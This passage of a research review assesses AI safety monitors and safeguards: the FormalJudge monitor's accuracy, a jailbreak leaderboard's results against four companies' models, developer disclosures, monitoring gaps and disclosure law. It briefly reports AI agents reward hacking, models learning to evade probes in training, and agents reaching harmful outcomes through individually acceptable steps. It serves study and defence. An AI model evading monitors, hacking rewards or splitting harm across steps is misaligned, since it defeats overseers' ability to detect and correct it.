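The table gives average accuracy across seven agent models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model in every monitor.

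| Test | Language model alone | Language model writing Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Meeting the user's requirements | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Fabricated results | 65% | 75% | 94% |

The correct answers came from a majority vote of three leading models, not from people. One of the three was Claude Opus 4.5, so the monitor and the answer key may share some errors.

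Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage over Python to formal proof, which can cover every possible input. But once the monitor has extracted the prices and dates, it only has to check one set of values, and a correct Python script would give the same result. Much of the gain may therefore come from breaking the task into simple questions.

The proof covers only the step from facts to verdict. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors came from the language model choosing the wrong rules or extracting the wrong facts. If a verdict depends on ten facts and the model has an independent 98% chance of getting each one right, it will get all ten right only about 82% of the time. In many of the other cases, Z3 would correctly derive a verdict from false premises.

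The researchers describe the design as immune to persuasion because Z3 doesn't use the agent's explanations. But the language model still reads some of the agent's output to extract facts, and planted instructions or fabricated files could mislead it. FormalJudge avoids this risk for prices, dates and other values that ordinary software can read from structured records. For those values, the guarantee is as reliable as the records and the rule. Software can't look up in such records whether a paragraph of chemistry would help someone make a weapon, so a language model would have to judge that, and an attacker could try to fool it.

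## How much research is there, and where is it thin?

Researchers have studied how to fool classifiers for more than twenty years, but much less is public about the monitors that AI companies run. Outsiders can rarely test a monitor separately from the model it protects, and most published miss rates come from the company that built the monitor.

### A crowded field and a newer one

Carlini has counted more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples, which suggests the topic is not neglected. In its 2023 essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI agreed that adversarial robustness was not neglected, but found that the research had brought only modest progress. One leading method could guarantee the correct label for only 54.6% of photographs under changes too small for a person to see. That is lower than the 62% of unaltered photographs that an ordinary network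 labelled correctly in 2012.

The essay also gave a reason to doubt that greater capability alone would fix the problem. Using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, a superhuman program that plays the board game Go, FAR.AI's researchers had trained a program that beat a superhuman version of it 97% of the time. KataGo lost this often even though a Go program's whole purpose is to withstand an opponent. The essay gave what it called subjective estimates of a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society and a 35% chance that they never would.

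But the essay's main concern was "helper" systems, such as monitors, which train or check a more important AI system. According to the essay, methods that still work when a helper has been fooled are highly neglected. Someone can therefore believe, without contradiction, that researchers have studied classifiers a great deal and monitors too little.

Carranza, Pai and colleagues made the second point in *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring*, presented at a 2023 workshop on adversarial machine learning. They treated the monitored model itself as the opponent, which might seem to behave reasonably while secretly working towards something else. They asked researchers who study attacks on classifiers to help detect this. Their appeal is weak evidence of a shortage, since people who work on a topic usually want others to join them.

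The field has also grown since 2023. By early 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both published detailed accounts of monitoring cascades that start with a probe. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse until recently, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about FAR.AI's newest tests.

### Comparing four companies' safeguards

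Those tests are the best public comparison between companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked flagship models from four developers in June and July 2026. They began with 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer picked.

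A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. The table shows the results for each company's newest model.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
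|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools and picks combinations at random. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones, so a skilled attacker would probably spend much less than $58. For this reason, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, calls its figures optimistic. The figures are most useful for ranking the models.

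The zeros for Claude and GPT are harder to interpret. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of random combinations could still be universal jailbreaks against either one. More importantly, every attack was static. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target because they cost too much to run at this scale, but acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that his red team had broken every leading model it tested, though doing so had become much harder. His examples include GPT-5, which is older than the models on the leaderboard.

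Grading errors could also hide jailbreaks. An attack counted as a success only if all three automated graders judged the reply harmful. Compared with people's labels on 600 replies, the graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. If those rates applied to every reply, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score above 75%. The high counts for Grok suggest that the graders miss a smaller share of blatant successes, but the true counts may well be higher for all four models.

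The leaderboard's main limitation for studying monitors is that it tests a company's safeguards as a whole. When an attack fails, a classifier may have blocked it or the model itself may have refused, so the results don't show how much of the gap between companies comes from their monitors.

FAR.AI has also done red-teaming for Anthropic and OpenAI. If the companies fixed the weaknesses it found, FAR.AI's tools would probably do worse against their models than equally good tools built by someone else. This wouldn't explain why the other two models were so easy to break.

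Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably gets dangerous help in the five fields. The standard relies on defences that some developers already use, such as separate filters for prompts and replies and monitors that read reasoning or activations. Failing it is strong evidence that a developer could do better, but passing is only weak evidence of security.

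A developer can also improve in one field and not in others. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, the number was about the same or higher for Grok 4.5.

### What developers say about their own monitors

Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off for contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, as The Next Web reported. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and that it raised its past assessment of the risk once it did. The new rating was still no higher than "low". Red-teaming the classifiers couldn't have revealed this failure, because the fault was in where the company had applied them.

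In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was moderately reassured because Anthropic had volunteered a lot of information it could have withheld, provided the company isn't silently leaving out the worst. Readers can't fully check whether it is. According to Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, the company removes text that could help people misuse its models and some commercially sensitive text. It gave METR, an independent evaluator, the full text and asked for its view of the redactions. Anthropic's February 2026 report lists several kinds of internal monitoring, including checks on the use of its coding agent and on proposed code changes, but an entire appendix is redacted.

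Even published research can give the wrong impression of what was tested. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) needed a clarification in April 2026, three days after it came out, because red-teamers had tested one key component of the monitoring system rather than the full system. Testing one component can miss a cascade's failures at other stages, or between two stages that each work well.

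OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards at each stage from research to public release. The company's October account of its internal monitors gives more detail about evaluation. OpenAI tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has red-teamers try to defeat them, and audits current internal traffic.

Each method has a blind spot. Recorded incidents include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed, and ordinary traffic contains few harmful cases. Results from simulated attacks depend on who or what wrote the attacks. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how testers generated them. Using several methods helps, but a developer still can't be sure that its tests resemble the attack it will face. OpenAI's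 *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses where the company's static tests, monitoring and adversarial audits each fall short.

Outsiders are beginning to get closer access. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitors from inside the company. The rules for these assessments cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication.

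monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, list claims that such evaluators should check. The first is that monitors cover every internal use. Others are that the monitors would detect a model running inside the company without permission, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. The last of these is a real question because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. If the monitor shares the monitored model's faults, it may not report them.

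### A proposal for reporting on written reasoning

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that developers report five things regularly:

1. whether qualified outsiders can read the model's raw reasoning and check relevant details of its architecture
2. how easily a person can follow the reasoning
3. whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer
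4. what share of harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
5. how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone

Davies and Bearman chose these measures from 21 candidates, scoring each from 1 to 5 on criteria such as how informative it would be and whether an outsider could verify it. About ten researchers commented on the top-scoring candidates. Davies and Bearman treat close rankings as only a rough guide, and they used judgement to decide between some candidates. For example, the ease of following the reasoning tied with a measure of its coverage and length at 18 points out of 25, and they chose the more direct measure.

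Davies and Bearman then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. All three fully reported the fifth item but only partly reported the other four. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five is feasible because at least one company has reported on each item. That is generous, since the reports on four items are only partial. The companies also use different tests, so readers can't tell which company's models have the most easily monitored reasoning.

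Disclosing a problem doesn't oblige a company to fix it. OpenAI disclosed that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and released the model anyway. The disclosure at least drew public criticism, and other developers and governments learned from it that the problem was getting worse.

The five items also leave out coverage, the share of relevant traffic that the monitor reads. A company could do well on all five while its monitor was switched off for some users, as Anthropic's classifiers were for contractors. Coverage would be worth adding as a sixth figure.

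### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they plan to manage severe risks. New York's RAISE Act will require such frameworks from January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act since August 2026.

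Companies have begun writing documents to fit these rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that explains how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria to find out what each one committed its company to do. But a framework can be vague, and a developer could probably publish an acceptable one without giving any monitor's miss rate.

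Audits and official evaluations could reveal much more, but only if auditors test the monitors in use. An auditor who just read Anthropic's policies in 2025 might have wrongly concluded that its biological-weapons classifiers covered contractors.

### Where the evidence is thinnest

Text classifiers meant to block weapons-related content have had the most thorough public testing. Probes have been tested much less against attackers who adapt. None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked was a probe. Kramár and colleagues gave their attacking model at most ten tries per request, compared with up to 800 in Nasr and colleagues' search.

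There is also little evidence on whether models learn to evade commercially used probes during reinforcement learning. Cundy and Gleave showed that this can happen when the probe helps to set the reward. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* observes that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's papers on deployed probes deal only with misuse. Neither examines whether a model could learn to evade a probe during training.

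Harm is harder to detect in very long sessions than in very long prompts. A probe can search a million tokens for one harmful passage, but an agent that works for days may do harm without taking any single harmful step. OpenAI gives an example in which each action looked acceptable but the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. It warns that a capable model can learn what a system misses when it approves one action at a time. After incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards to assess whole sequences.

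OpenAI recommends testing monitors on sessions as long as real ones, but public tests rarely come close to that length. The leaderboard, for instance, uses chat prompts with at most a few scripted follow-ups and doesn't test agents.

There is also little evidence on how well companies can follow one person across several accounts. Brown and colleagues' defence against harm split across requests keeps a record for each user, so it fails if someone spreads the requests over several accounts. In its 2025 critique *ChatGPT Agent*, AI Lab Watch doubts that OpenAI's bans would work, because people could open other accounts. Developers could help settle this by publishing how many banned users return and how long it takes to catch them again.

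According to the same critique, misuse through a company's service is relatively easy to solve, and misaligned models and stolen model weights are more worrying. If so, research on multiple accounts is less urgently needed than research on models that evade their monitors. The leaderboard gives some reason to doubt this, since two of the four companies still hadn't solved the misuse problem by mid-2026.

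Research on false alarms is also thin. The main study of deliberately triggered ones tested only open guard models, so it reveals little about private monitors. There may already be too many accidental false alarms for people to handle. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs but raised three false alarms for every two correct ones.

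That means 60% of the flags were wrong, and the share would be higher where reward hacking is rarer. Little is known about how trained reviewers would do with such a queue.

### Why these gaps persist

Academic researchers mostly study open guard models because they can download them. Developers have reasons to keep their own systems closed. Raw reasoning could help a competitor train its models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Details of a model's architecture could also leak. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to give access only to qualified groups, such as government bodies, accredited researchers and embedded evaluators. METR has already read raw reasoning from several developers' internal models under agreed terms.

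This arrangement protects secrets, but it leaves the research to a few organisations that depend on the developers' cooperation. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may hesitate to publish a harsh result. OpenAI's rules on disputes and conflicts of interest are meant to reduce this pressure, but it is too early to say how well they work.

Good tests also require many attacks. Running all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations on all 360 of its harmful requests against four models would take 2.16 million attacks. Timm and colleagues instead screened the combinations on small samples and ran the full test only on those that did well. An adaptive search with 800 attempts for each request and model would add up to another 1.15 million attempts, even if the researchers ran it only once.

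Work on safeguards can delay a developer's model training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. A company that expects its competitors to keep going has a reason to do less of this work.

Publishing a working jailbreak helps criminals as well as researchers, but withholding it prevents others from checking the result. FAR.AI held some attacks back, published only shortened examples and sent full transcripts privately to the companies affected. Publication can also spoil a test, because developers tend to block the exact prompts that circulate widely. A monitor may then score higher on a public benchmark without getting any better at stopping new attacks.

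Private reporting would avoid some of this, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report a jailbreak to the company responsible. Cybersecurity has had a reporting system for decades. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so a researcher who stays silent may leave a fixable weakness open.
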